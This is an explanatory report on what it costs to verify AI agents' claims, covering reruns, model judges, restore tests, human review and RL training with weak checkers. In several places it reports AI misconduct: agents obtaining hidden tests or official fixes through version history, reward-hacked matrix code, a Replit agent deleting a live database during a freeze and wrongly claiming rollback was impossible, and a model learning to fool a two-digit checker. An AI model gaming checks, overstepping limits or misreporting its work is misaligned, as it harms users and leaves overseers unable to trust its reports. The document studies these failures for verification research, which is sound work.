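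A missing log entry refutes a claim only if the log is complete. If the runtime records every command, and the agent had no other way to run one, then a log without a test command refutes "I ran the tests". If the log may have gaps, the claim is unsettled. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) describes a system that abstains in such cases, so that missing evidence never counts as a pass. In a trial on 30 new transactions, it distinguished cases with complete evidence from cases missing the final record, with negligible overhead. Sanayei and colleagues' checker is stricter and marks a criterion as failed if it runs out of budget before finding the evidence. That can penalise an agent for a true claim whose record was hard to find.

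## Claims that need a rerun or a model judge

A log can show that the tests passed when the agent ran them, but the agent may have edited a file afterwards. To check the claim "The tests pass", someone has to rerun them on the final version of the files. Claims such as "The summary matches its source" have no test to rerun, so a person or a model has to find the relevant evidence and judge it.

### What a rerun costs

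A rerun usually starts with a container, an isolated copy of the project and the software it depends on. NVIDIA's *SWE RL Case Study* (2026) describes a training setup in which a coding agent works in one container and the final tests run in a fresh one. The fresh container is useful because an agent can change its own container in ways that make the tests pass only there.

In *SWE-MiniSandbox*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) timed these parts while training small coding agents. Preparing a container took about 90 seconds, and computing the reward from the tests took 15 or 16 seconds. A rollout averaged around 350 seconds, so computing the reward took less than 5% of the time. A lighter kind of isolation without containers cut preparation to about 24 seconds and the reward computation to 10 or 11. It also cut the storage needed for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from 605 gigabytes to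 89.

If a second container takes as long to prepare as the first, the check lasts about 105 seconds, and the tests take only a seventh of that. The price is still low. NVIDIA estimates that each task needs about one processor core. At an assumed 5 cents per core-hour, one check costs about 0.15 cents and a million checks about $1,500. A test suite that runs for an hour on one core would cost 5 cents.

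How a container starts can change these figures a lot. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of running an agent's environment. For a trivial task, the slowest took up to 110 times as long to start as the fastest. When the task included downloading a project, changing it and running its tests, the ratio fell to 1.9. The fastest start came from a hosted service, and the researchers work for Daytona, which sells such a service. Whatever the provider, each extra second per rollout adds 278 hours of machine time per million rollouts.

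### Waiting for the slowest test

The delay from a check can matter more than its price. Many training methods compare several rollouts of the same task, so they can't use any of them until the last one has a score. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps generating rollouts while the model trains and discards any more than four updates out of date. At one point an overloaded server delayed so many rollouts that the system discarded 27 per update. Spreading the load cut this to 0.8 and shortened each update from 22 minutes to 11.6. Those delays came from generating text, but slow tests would hold up rollouts in the same way.

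NVIDIA's training step took about 20 minutes for coding tasks and about seven for its other environments. Running the tests probably explains little of the difference, because NVIDIA names text generation as the main obstacle to larger batches, and tests took only a small share of the time in Yuan and colleagues' measurements.

Some developers limit the tests anyway. "To accelerate training", Together AI ran only a selected sample of each task's tests when training its coding agent DeepSWE, and allowed 5 minutes instead of the official evaluation's 30. The time limit prevents one slow test from holding up 511 other rollouts, but a correct repair gets no reward if its tests take six minutes.

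Larger test suites also cause more false alarms, because some tests fail at random, for example when they depend on timing. If a suite has 1,000 tests and each fails at random once in 10,000 runs, the suite rejects about 10% of correct programs. Repeating the tests helps find the unreliable ones. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran suspicious tests 20 times on the developers' own fix to filter out those that failed at random. A test that fails one time in twenty still has a 36% chance of passing all 20 runs. This screening adds to the cost of building the check.

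### What a partial test suite misses

Rerunning the tests settles the claim "The tests pass", but the reader usually wants to know whether the repair works. SWE-bench checks a repair by running only the test files that the developers changed when they made their own repair. Those files are the most likely to be relevant, and running them takes less time than running every test file, but a repair that passes them can still break something that other files test.

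Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' tests on the repairs that SWE-bench Verified had accepted from three coding agents. On average, 7.8% of the repairs failed. The best agent's score fell from 62.2% to 57.0%.

The full suite also misses errors. Wang and colleagues had a language model write tests to find differences in behaviour between an agent's repair and the developers' repair, and these tests found a difference for 29.6% of the accepted repairs. A difference is not always an error, since a bug report may leave some behaviour open. They examined 77 of these repairs by hand and found 22 certainly wrong and 4 right, but couldn't decide about the other 51. From this they estimated that about 11% of all accepted repairs were wrong.

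In one case, a geometry program wrongly rejected ordinary coordinates as imaginary when run in a certain mode. The agent turned off the error in that mode, which resolved the error in the bug report but also made the program accept coordinates that really were imaginary.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, went further and strengthened the tests themselves. They had a model write tests for lines of code that the existing tests never ran. The model then wrote plausible but incorrect repairs, and added tests to reject any that passed. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted repairs by 30 leading agents, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

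Some of those rejections may be false alarms. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that an inspection of all 500 tasks had found 53 with new tests that depended on details of the developers' own repair. Yu and colleagues revised or removed those tests before counting the rejections, but the count still depends on whether the remaining tests check only for what the task requires.

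Liu and colleagues tested whether this matters for training. They started with 17,861 tasks whose tests failed on the broken program and passed on the developers' repair, which is the usual standard for a valid task. For 5,351 of these tasks (30%), a plausible wrong repair still earned full reward. They strengthened the tests for most of those 5,351, then trained the same 4-billion-parameter model twice on the same 4,889 tasks, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones.

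The model trained with the stronger tests solved 59.1% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the model trained with the weaker tests never got above 55.5% in 350 steps. The weaker tests had made progress look faster during training. By step 250, the model trained with them appeared to have mastered 40.9% of the tasks, compared with 29.0% for the other model, but part of that apparent mastery was false passes. Most of the paper's comparisons rest on a single training run each, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the model trained with the stronger tests scored higher at every point where Liu and colleagues compared the two.

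The stronger tests cost more to build but perhaps add little to the running time. A later section covers another option, running the full suite on only a sample of rollouts.

Even a perfect test suite can't show where a repair came from, so a copied repair passes a rerun like any other. In 19 of 60 trials with a larger model, Liu and colleagues found that the agent had obtained the official repair or the hidden tests, mostly through the project's version history. The cheating stopped when they removed the later history and blocked network access.

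### How a judge gathers evidence

Many claims have no test suite. Sanayei and colleagues built their checker, called Sauron, for work such as auditing subscriptions or preparing a morning briefing, where the requirements are a list of written criteria. It works in four steps:

1. A small model groups the criteria that probably need the same evidence, with up to 12 in a group. It also writes a short guide to where the evidence may be, which doesn't count as evidence itself.
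2. For each group, a larger model called the investigator searches the environment state and the transcript. Each query returns a limited amount of text, so the model never has to read the whole record.
3. The investigator proposes facts and gives the location of the evidence for each one. A separate verifier opens that location. A program compares exact values, and a model that sees only the proposed fact and the cited passage judges anything that needs interpretation.
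4. The investigator proposes a verdict on each criterion. Another component accepts it only if verified facts support it.

In the house-fund example, one criterion requires the agent to have checked the user's bank account before it reported the spending total. The final report can't show this. The investigator already found the account lookup when it checked the Amazon figure, so it only needs to find the report in the transcript and confirm that the lookup came first. If the investigator proposed the claim that the agent had emailed the report but cited a source the verifier couldn't retrieve, the verifier would reject the claim.

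Claims about "all" or "every" also need a check that the verified facts cover the whole set. For groups of eight or more criteria, this check uses a separate model call.

### The price of a verdict

Sanayei and colleagues compared Sauron with four other judges on 100 recorded runs of a personal-assistant agent. People had already marked 2,586 criteria as met or unmet. In the results below, every judge uses the same large model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and each cost is the average per criterion.

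| Judge | What it can read besides the agent's final response | Cents per criterion | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | Nothing | 3 | 0.65 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | State and transcript | 9 | 0.52 |
| Sauron | State and transcript | 12 | 0.96 |
| Gandalf | State | 15 | 0.92 |
| Archipelago | Copies of the state from before and after the run | 80 | 0.92 |

F1 measures how well a judge finds the unmet criteria. It combines precision, the share of flagged criteria that really are unmet, with recall, the share of unmet criteria that the judge flags:

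**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

If 10 criteria are unmet and a judge flags 8, 6 of them correctly, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6, and its F1 is 0.67. About 30% of the criteria in this test were unmet, so a judge that flagged every criterion would have an F1 of 0.46.

The more expensive judges in this table aren't always more accurate. Archipelago costs about seven times as much as Sauron and is less accurate. What a judge reads matters more than its price. The clearest evidence comes from a smaller test in which Sanayei and colleagues removed parts of Sauron. Without access to the transcript, its F1 fell by 0.15 and its cost stayed the same. Giving it the whole transcript at once, instead of letting it search, raised F1 by only 0.01 and tripled the cost.

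A judge with access to the evidence can still be inaccurate. Agent-as-a-Judge could read both the state and the transcript, but it scored only slightly better than flagging everything. It was designed for code-writing tasks and follows a fixed routine for finding files. It wrongly rejected 1,093 criteria that people had marked as met, and in training such errors would punish many true claims.

The choice of model affects price much more than accuracy. Sauron with the small model GPT-5.6 Luna cost 0.3 cents per criterion and still reached an F1 of 0.91. The large model reading only the agent's response cost ten times as much and was far less accurate. A run had 26 criteria on average, so checking a run with Sauron costs about $3 with the large model and 8 cents with the small one. Checking 100,000 runs would cost about $300,000 or $8,000.

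Checking that something is absent costs more, because it can mean reading the whole transcript. In another test, on 148 transcripts of real agent failures, each criterion stated that the transcript contained no error of a certain type, and Sauron's cost rose to about 27 cents per criterion. Sauron beat the two other judges in that test. But on the larger of the two transcript sets, it located only 73% of the errors that people had marked, and got both the location and type right for 44%.

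All 100 personal-assistant runs came from one agent, and Sanayei and colleagues didn't use Sauron to train anything. The scores therefore don't show how Sauron would perform against a model that had learned to exploit it.

### A judge that looks for counterexamples

Sauron mostly reads evidence that already exists. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also produces new evidence by running experiments on the agent's work. One model breaks the agent's account into claims. Another lists the task's requirements without seeing that account, so the agent can't reduce the task to the part it finished. A critic then looks for ways that wrong work could meet every requirement or correct work could fail one. Separate models choose a procedure for each check, run it and review the result. An ordinary program computes the verdict from the results, so no model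 can award a pass directly.

One task was to write code that finds a small matrix's largest eigenvalue and the matching eigenvector faster than a standard library does. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor, so checking an answer requires multiplying the matrix by the list once. The agent wrote a shortcut for two-by-two matrices that subtracts a matrix entry from the eigenvalue. After trying 4,083 inputs, the verifier found one where the code failed, a matrix with some entries near 10²³ and others smaller than one. Rounding made the difference exactly zero, and the code returned a wrong eigenvector.

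The benchmark had given this code full reward. Its two correctness tests used the same random matrix for each size, and its speed test discarded the answers without checking them. Sun and colleagues call the code reward hacking. The agent may have been careless, but it kept the shortcut after its own stress test reported a failure on a two-by-two matrix. Either way, anyone can confirm that the code fails by running it once on that matrix.

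Sun and colleagues also used the verifier to choose among five recorded attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks. The choice mattered in only 36 tasks, because in the others the attempts had all passed or all failed. The verifier ranked a passing attempt first in 30 of the 36. A judge that used the same model but only scored transcripts did so in 24, and most of its scores were between 0.45 and 0.55. The scoring was lenient toward the verifier, since a task counted as a success if a passing attempt tied for first.

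These checks take far longer than the work they check. An attempt took about 3 minutes and cost 2 cents to produce, while checking it took tens of minutes. At that speed, one check could take longer than NVIDIA's 20-minute training step.

The verifier can also help an agent that is still working. In a separate experiment, an agent that received counterexamples along the way completed 73 of 87 command-line tasks, compared with 63 without them. But the runs took about ten times as long, and Sun and colleagues didn't test how the agent would do with the same extra time but no verifier.

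### When the judge trusts the agent's account

A judge that reads only the final response has little evidence beyond what the agent says. Sanayei and colleagues measured the effect by inserting faults into recorded runs, such as a claim about an action the agent never took, and pairing each faulty run with a clean one. Reading only the final response, Autorubric judged 51% of the faulty runs correctly and misjudged 68% of the clean ones. With the full transcript, it judged 84% of the faulty runs correctly and misjudged 13% of the clean ones, but its price rose from 2 cents per case to 26. Sauron judged 97% of the faulty runs correctly and misjudged 2% of the clean ones.

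Checking the state doesn't always solve the problem, because the agent may have written the state too. Sun and colleagues describe a task in which the agent had to rank documents by their similarity to a query and save the fifth one. The agent got the ranking wrong, but the verifier passed the answer because the saved document matched the agent's own recorded ranking. A stronger verifier model didn't treat that ranking as the truth and reported only partial support. But in a database-recovery task, both verifier models compared the agent's answer with a database the agent had repaired, and passed a failed attempt.

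A transcript can also lose evidence before it reaches the judge. Long records often contain summaries, combined steps or the results of subagents whose own work isn't shown. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) asked model judges to repeat verdicts they had got right, this time with some steps hidden. When a combined step or a subagent hid the details, the judges gave a wrong verdict or no verdict in about 31% of cases. Restoring the missing record recovered 85.5% of the failures, including those caused by shortened histories. Judges that gave a direct verdict tended to get it wrong, while those that first had to assess the evidence more often gave no verdict. The second kind of failure is easier to handle in a training environment, because the grader can send an undecided claim to a stronger check.

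Judges with good evidence can still read a criterion too literally. Sauron disagreed with the human markers on 65 of the 2,586 criteria, and in 48 of these it read the criterion more strictly than they did. One criterion required a billing date of May 22, 2026, and Sauron rejected a report that gave the date as "May 22". Agent-as-a-Verifier rejected a working video-processing program because it used a standard part of Python that wasn't on the task's list of permitted libraries. A stronger model made the same mistake. These errors come more from the wording of the criterion than from the evidence, so a longer investigation is unlikely to fix them.

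## Claims that need an experiment, a wait or a human reviewer

A judge can't settle some claims by reading the records, because the evidence doesn't exist yet. Nobody knows whether a backup works until somebody restores it, or whether a repair will last a month until the month is over. The checker has to run an experiment, wait, or ask a person for a judgement that no written rule can replace.

### What a restore test takes

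A log line such as "backup completed" shows that a program finished writing a file, but not that the backup can be restored. When someone loads the file into a working system, it may turn out to have gaps, or the application may fail to start with it.

GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes what can happen without restore tests. An engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, deleted about 300 gigabytes from the main database by mistake. The storage for the company's daily backups turned out to be empty, because the backup job used a version of the backup program that didn't match the database and stopped with an error. The mail system had rejected the job's error emails, and nobody had been responsible for testing restores. GitLab recovered from a copy that an engineer had made six hours earlier for another purpose, and lost the records of roughly 5,000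 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

A glance at the storage would have exposed this failure in seconds. A restore test also catches failures that leave a plausible file behind. It has four main steps:

1. Provision a machine with enough storage, separate from the live system.
2. Copy the data back from the backup.
3. Check the data's integrity, for example by comparing row counts and checksums with the original.
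4. Start the application on the restored data and try some ordinary operations.

For a large database, the copying alone takes hours. With 2 terabytes of data and a speed of 200 megabytes per second, the time is:

**2,000,000 MB ÷ 200 MB per second = 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours**

Copying takes much longer on slow storage. GitLab's disks ran at only about 60 megabits (7.5 megabytes) per second, and its copy took around 18 hours. At that speed, 2 terabytes would take three days.

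The integrity check is needed even if the application starts. GitLab restored from a test system whose setup routine removed all webhooks, the settings that send notices of changes to other programs. The site could run without them, so starting it would not have revealed the loss. The engineers had to recover the webhooks from a second copy.

A single test has a moderate price. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, charges $1.50 for each backup tested, plus 2 cents per gigabyte restored for one type of file storage. Testing a 2-terabyte backup costs $41.50, plus any charge for keeping the restored copy. The service restores the backup, records how long this takes and later deletes the copy. Checking the restored data is an optional step, but AWS tells customers they must also verify that the data is usable.

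One successful restore may not be enough to show that backups work. *Back Up Government Data*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, advises state and local governments to test whether they can restore data quickly, in full and in part, and go back at least seven days. An agent that has only restored last night's backup in full hasn't tested a partial restore or one from a week ago.

Restoring a 2-terabyte database for each of 100,000 training rollouts would cost about $4 million and take 280,000 hours of copying. Training environments can use much smaller databases, which a later section covers.

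Agents can also wrongly claim that something will not work. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives, according to Fortune (2025). The user, entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, had imposed a freeze to prevent changes. The agent told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier version, would not work, but he recovered the data anyway. Lemkin thought the agent had either made up the answer or not known about the recovery options.

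One successful recovery is enough to refute the claim "the data can't be recovered". Confirming the claim is harder, because when one method fails, another might still work. If the claim is false, it could also do lasting damage, since a user who believes it may never try to recover the data.

### How many clean runs a fix needs

"This change fixed the crash" is a claim about what would have happened without the change. An agent's log often shows a crash before the change and a clean run after it. If the crash happens every time, one run of each version may be enough. But if the program crashes only occasionally, it will usually run cleanly whether or not the change fixed it.

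Suppose the program crashes in 10% of runs and the agent's change does nothing. One run of the new version then has a 90% chance of being clean, and n runs in a row have a chance of 0.9^n. To bring this below 5%, a checker needs:

**0.9^n < 0.05, so n ≥ 29**

The chance is 5.2% after 28 clean runs and 4.7% after 29. The number of runs needed to bring it below 5% is about 3 divided by the crash rate. The table below uses the previous section's estimates of 105 seconds and 0.15 cents for a rerun in a fresh container.

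| Crash rate before the change | Clean runs needed | Time, one run after another | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 9 minutes | Under 1 cent |
| 10% | 29 | 51 minutes | 4 cents |
| 1% | 299 | 8.7 hours | 45 cents |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3.6 days | $4.50 |

Running the tests on many machines at once shortens the wait without changing the price much. Even the rarest crash in the table costs far less to check than the 2-terabyte restore.

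But 29 runs are enough only if the checker already knows the crash rate. If the old version crashed in 3 of 30 runs, its estimated crash rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. At 2%, the checker would need 149 clean runs.

The safer method is to run both versions side by side, which takes more runs than the simple formula suggests. Suppose that in 29 runs of each version, the old one crashes three times and the new one never does. If the change made no difference, all three crashes would still fall on the old version about 12% of the time. With five crashes in 50 runs of each version, all five would fall on the old version by chance only about 3% of the time.

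Running the old version again also helps detect a change in conditions. If the crash occurred only while a server was busy, and the server is no longer busy, both versions will run without crashing. The new version's 29 clean runs are then no evidence that the repair worked.

A partial repair can also pass. A change that cuts the crash rate from 10% to 3% has a 41% chance of getting through 29 runs without a crash. The claim "This change fixed the crash" would then be false, because the change only made the crash rarer.

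The 5% threshold limits how often useless changes pass, but more than 5% of the changes that pass can still be useless. Suppose 100 rollouts claim a fix and only 10 of the fixes are real. About 4 of the 90 useless changes will pass by luck, so if all 10 real fixes pass too, about 4 of the 14 rewarded claims are false. A model that rarely succeeds therefore needs a stricter test than one that usually does.

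Finally, an agent may have made five edits before the crash disappeared. To find out whether each edit was necessary, the checker has to remove it, keep the other four, and see whether the crash comes back. Testing all five edits at 29 runs each adds 145 runs. If the crash returns at its old rate, each set of 29 runs still has a 5% chance of missing it.

### Claims about "none" and "all"

To confirm that no input crashes a program, a checker has to cover every input. A program with 30 on/off settings has 2^30 combinations, or about 1.07 billion. Testing them at one per millisecond takes 12 days, and each additional setting doubles the time. Refuting the claim takes one millisecond once somebody knows which combination fails, but finding a failing input can take much longer. In the earlier eigenvector example, the verifier needed 4,083 tries.

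Random sampling supports a weaker claim. If 299 randomly chosen inputs all work, a checker can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of inputs fail, by the same arithmetic as for the crash, but no such sample can show that none fail. The inputs also have to resemble the ones users will send, or the 1% figure won't apply to real use.

A claim about an agent's future behaviour, such as "The agent will never delete customer data", covers more cases than anyone can list. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that this is because agents are designed to handle new situations without step-by-step instructions. It adds that most organisations that deploy agents can't afford to test their behaviour thoroughly over many steps.

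*Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of covering more cases. It studied agents that rewrite their own "skills", which are reusable instructions and code. Accepting a rewrite means relying on the claim that it breaks nothing that used to work. To check this claim, the system generates eight tests per skill from the skill's earlier runs, then accepts the rewrite, sends it back for repair or rejects it.

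One rewrite restricted a skill to a single customer's ID. It passed all eight tests because none involved another customer, but a set of twelve tests caught the error.

Covering a few more of the old tasks was expensive. When the system replaced its tests every 50 rounds, they covered 86% of the old tasks and added 14% to the cost of running the agent. Replacing them after every rewrite raised coverage to 89% and the added cost to 23.5%. Much of the damage happened on uncovered tasks. An accepted rewrite made a given uncovered task worse 18% of the time, compared with 4% for a covered task.

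The tests were weakest on irreversible actions, such as sending a message to an outside recipient. In a separate trial with deliberately harmful rewrites, the system missed 47% of those that triggered such actions too early. It ran each test in a simulated environment that it reset afterwards, and such tests cover an action's outside effects poorly.

### Waiting for a forecast to come true

Checking the claim "The repair will hold for a month" may take only a few seconds of work, such as searching the error log for new crashes, but nobody can do that work until the month is over.

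Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, include this delay in a formula for what it costs a person to verify a result:

**cost to verify = w × t / S**

Here w is the reviewer's wage, t is the time until the true outcome is known, and S is the reviewer's experience. The time t ranges from milliseconds for a coding error to years for an investment in a young company. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often predict the outcome, but experts also earn more. If wages rise faster with experience than efficiency does, hiring a more experienced reviewer makes verification more expensive.

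The formula includes the entire wait in the cost, even if the reviewer does almost nothing during it. Catalini and colleagues justify this by noting that someone remains responsible for any undiscovered error. This far overestimates wages, since the reviewer can do other work in the meantime. But the emphasis on delay is right for training, because a result that arrives too late can't influence the model.

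Training leaves little time to wait for an outcome. NVIDIA's coding steps took about 20 minutes each, so a run of 350 steps would last about five days. A claim about the next 30 days would resolve more than three weeks after training ended. The system Liu and colleagues describe discards rollouts more than four updates old, so at 11.6 minutes per update, the outcome would have to arrive within about 46 minutes.

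An immediate test can replace part of the wait. Yi and colleagues studied 204 changes to agent skills that a public project had accepted over twelve months. Of these, 23 (11%) later needed a fix because they broke something that had worked before. They then tested each change using only what was known before the project accepted it. Their system rejected 16 changes and asked for repairs to 17 more. Those 33 included 11 of the 23 changes that later needed a fix, or about half. The true number of failures may be higher, since users may have tolerated some problems that nobody fixed.

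Hedged forecasts are even harder to check. If an agent writes that a data transfer will "probably" finish by Friday, one late transfer doesn't prove it wrong. A checker would have to collect many such forecasts and see whether they came true about as often as "probably" implies. This can show whether the agent's forecasts are reliable in general, but not whether any one of them was correct.

### How accurately people check

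A person has to judge a claim like "The design is sound", because even when all the evidence is available, there is no written rule for deciding whether the claim is true. Human reviewers are slow and make mistakes.

Yi and colleagues measured both in an experiment with 18 graduate students in software engineering. Each student reviewed 60 rewrites of agent skills and judged whether they preserved the skills' earlier behaviour. Sometimes the students saw only the changed lines, and sometimes they also saw records of three runs, or the generated tests and their results. The correct answers came from a separate audit that ran the skills.

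| What the reviewer saw | Correct | Harmful rewrites accepted | Harmless rewrites flagged | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed lines only | 54.8% | 18.0% | 24.6% | 95.2 seconds |
| Changed lines and records of three runs | About 67% | 12.1% | 15.9% | 82.7 seconds |
| Changed lines and tests with results | 84.6% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 61.4 seconds |

With the tests, reviewers were faster and more accurate, making about 2.4 times as many correct judgements per hour, and they agreed with each other more often. The figures in each row don't account for every judgement, presumably because reviewers left some items undecided.

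At an assumed wage of $50 per hour, a judgement costs about $1.32 without the tests and 85 cents with them. With the tests, judging 100,000 claims would take one person 1,700 hours, or most of a working year, and cost about $85,000 in wages. More than one in seven of the judgements would not be correct.

The experiment shows that tests help reviewers, but it doesn't show that human review is more accurate than the tests alone. The items came from a set of 600 rewrites, on which the automatic system was right about 90% of the time. A reviewer who simply copied its decisions would probably have scored higher than the students, who were right 84.6% of the time. Human review would be most valuable for behaviour that the tests don't cover, but the experiment did not measure that separately.

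The wider evidence has similar limits. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies of people checking AI mostly use artificial tasks and indirect measures. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), nearly all the experimental evidence it draws on predates agents that work alone for long stretches. A reviewer who needs a minute to check a short rewrite could need hours to check a day of an agent's work. The book also cites a study in which people checked AI output more thoroughly when checking took less effort, which suggests that making evidence easy to inspect improves the review as well as shortening it.

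### When experts disagree

The students' judgements could be checked against a correct answer, but the only check on an expert's opinion of a research plan or design may be another expert's opinion.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience in the field, to judge 135 research proposals that a model had written. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it in pairs. Each researcher spent 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion on a set of 15 proposals, or 10 minutes per proposal. The four researchers together therefore spent 40 minutes on each proposal, which would cost about $67 at an assumed $100 per hour.

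Despite that effort, the experts hardly agreed. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences between two proposals with those of the researchers in the other discussion pair. The preferences matched 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards, about what chance would produce. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons.

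Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal much higher than the other. They estimated that other researchers would agree 77% of the time on the 92 remaining pairs. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%. Even in these clear cases, a second expert would disagree about once in every four to six comparisons.

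Some disagreements arose because a researcher had misread a proposal, which more time can fix. Others were real disputes about whether a technique would work. Hiring another expert might reveal such a dispute, but someone would have to do the research to settle it. Even when two experts agree, they can both be wrong.

A single expert's approval is weak evidence for an agent's claim that a design is sound. A narrower claim is easier to judge. For example, "the design handles the loss of one server" can be tested by switching off a server in a copy of the system, without anyone's opinion of the whole design.

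Models can't yet replace the experts on this task. The best model Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of the 92 pairs.

### Is human checking capacity the scarce input?

Catalini and colleagues argue that as AI makes work cheap to produce, human capacity to verify it becomes the main limit on economic growth. The cost of having AI do a task falls as computing power and knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying the result depends on people's time and experience, which grow much more slowly. They call the difference the measurability gap:

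**measurability gap = m_A − m_H**

Here m_A is the share of tasks that AI can do for less than a human would charge, and m_H is the share whose results people can afford to verify. If m_A is 70% and m_H is 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use AI for many tasks that nobody can afford to verify, because the firms keep the profits while other people bear part of the risk.

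Catalini and colleagues also expect a shortage of good reviewers. People learn to judge work by doing it, often in junior jobs, and AI is taking over many of the tasks in those jobs. When experts correct an AI system, their corrections become training data that helps later systems replace them. Catalini and colleagues doubt that AI can make up for the shortage by checking other AI, because both systems may miss the same errors.

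Yi and colleagues found evidence of such blind spots. They tested five models as both agent and test writer, in all 25 pairings. Every agent did worst with tests from its own model family. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 115.2 with its own tests and 119.9 with tests by Claude Opus 4.7, where the score is the sum of its accuracy on old tasks and on new ones. This suggests that having a different company's model write the tests would partly remedy the problem without taking any human time.

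The argument's main weakness is its definitions. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, once a check becomes measurable, such as passing a software test, it counts as part of the work rather than as verification. The remaining verification needs human judgement by definition, so people are the limit on it, but this doesn't show that much verification remains.

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) offers a way to take its size into account. It separates the share of checking that machines can scale up, m, from the rest, which uses human time. When people can't keep up, the share of work that gets checked is:

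**checked share = m + (1 − m) × (human capacity ÷ human workload)**

Suppose people have time to check a tenth of the work that machines can't. If machines can check nothing, 10% of the work gets checked, and doubling the work cuts that to 5%. If machines can check 90%, the total checked is 91%, and doubling the work lowers it only to 90.5%, so the same shortage of human time matters far less. But these percentages treat all checks as equally important, and the unchecked 9% could contain the most dangerous errors.

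The human capacity to check AI output isn't fixed either. The students in the experiment by Yi and colleagues needed 35% less time when they could see tests, and made fewer mistakes. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the work of Catalini and colleagues, overstates their position when it describes the time a person needs to check AI output as "fixed by biology". Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in tools that make an agent's behaviour easier to inspect.

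How organisations will respond is uncertain. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) describes two possible futures. Organisations may keep human judgement as the final authority and accept that this limits how much they can check. Or they may have AI systems check each other's work and keep human review for uncertain or high-stakes decisions. If the automated checks work, they would weaken the case that human capacity limits growth.

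People may lose the ability to step in when routine checks fail. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) analyses this risk with a mathematical model of an organisation that decides how much checking skill to develop in its staff. In the model, better routine checks lower the organisation's expected costs. They also reduce the benefit of developing that skill, at least if the routine checks already catch half of the errors, so the organisation invests less in it. If the routine checks later break down, the organisation may catch fewer errors than if they had never improved.

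## What training does to claims that go unchecked

Training has to score every rollout, including those whose reports contain claims that nobody could check in time. If the grader ignores a false claim or passes it by mistake, the claim gets whatever reward the whole rollout gets.

Suppose an agent attempts the same repair eight times. In three attempts it fixes the fault and reports that the repair works. In two it reports the same thing, but the repair doesn't work and a weak check misses the error. In the other three it admits that it couldn't find the fault. The five apparent successes each score 1 and the three admissions each score 0, so the average is 0.625. GRPO, a common training method, compares each score with the group's average. The apparent successes are 0.375 above it, so training reinforces the false claims as strongly as the true ones. The admissions are 0.625 below it, so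 training makes them rarer.

### A checker that reads two digits

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives an extreme example. A small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace sequences of digits according to stated rules. An answer was correct only if every digit was right, but the checker read only the last two. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last two digits and an error somewhere before them, so copying the hint always passed the check even though the answer was wrong. If the correct answer was 5284, for example, the hint might be 9184.

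Before the reinforcement learning, the model was trained on a mix of examples: 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the checker accepts, and 40% answers that it rejects. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct, a failure that the reward alone would not have revealed.

Copied answers won out even though they earned the same reward as correct ones. Moya and colleagues identify two reasons this can happen. First, the model learns from its own answers, so the more common kind of passing answer is reinforced more. In their simplest example, with one answer of each kind, passing errors gain on correct answers exactly when they are already more common. Second, an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones can favour passing errors even more. In the digit task, correct and copied answers started out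 about equally common, and copying a hint is probably easier for a small model than applying the rules.

In a simpler simulation without a language model, reward and correctness rose together when errors made up 10% of accepted answers at the start. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. The same weak check can therefore help or harm, depending on how often the model's accepted answers are already wrong.

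The digit experiment shows what can happen, not how often it does. Every prompt contained the exploit, and the model had practised it beforehand.

### Why the training record can't expose the errors

Moya and colleagues also prove that, in general, nobody can detect such errors from the training record alone, even when that record includes every prompt, answer, verdict and update to the model.

The proof compares two possible worlds in which the checker gives the same verdicts. In the first, every answer it accepts is correct, and in the second, some are wrong. If training starts from the same model and uses the same random choices, the first answer and its reward are the same in both worlds, so the first update is too, and so is every later step. Because the two training records are identical, a monitor that reads only the record must either raise a false alarm in the first world or miss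 the errors in the second. Zhao's proof about the unlogged email has the same form.

A developer who knows only that errors exist can't tell which answers are wrong or reduce the errors safely. Any adjustment based only on the record would do the same thing if the correct answers and the errors were swapped, so it can't guarantee to suppress the errors and spare the correct answers. This applies to the common precaution of limiting how far training can move the model.

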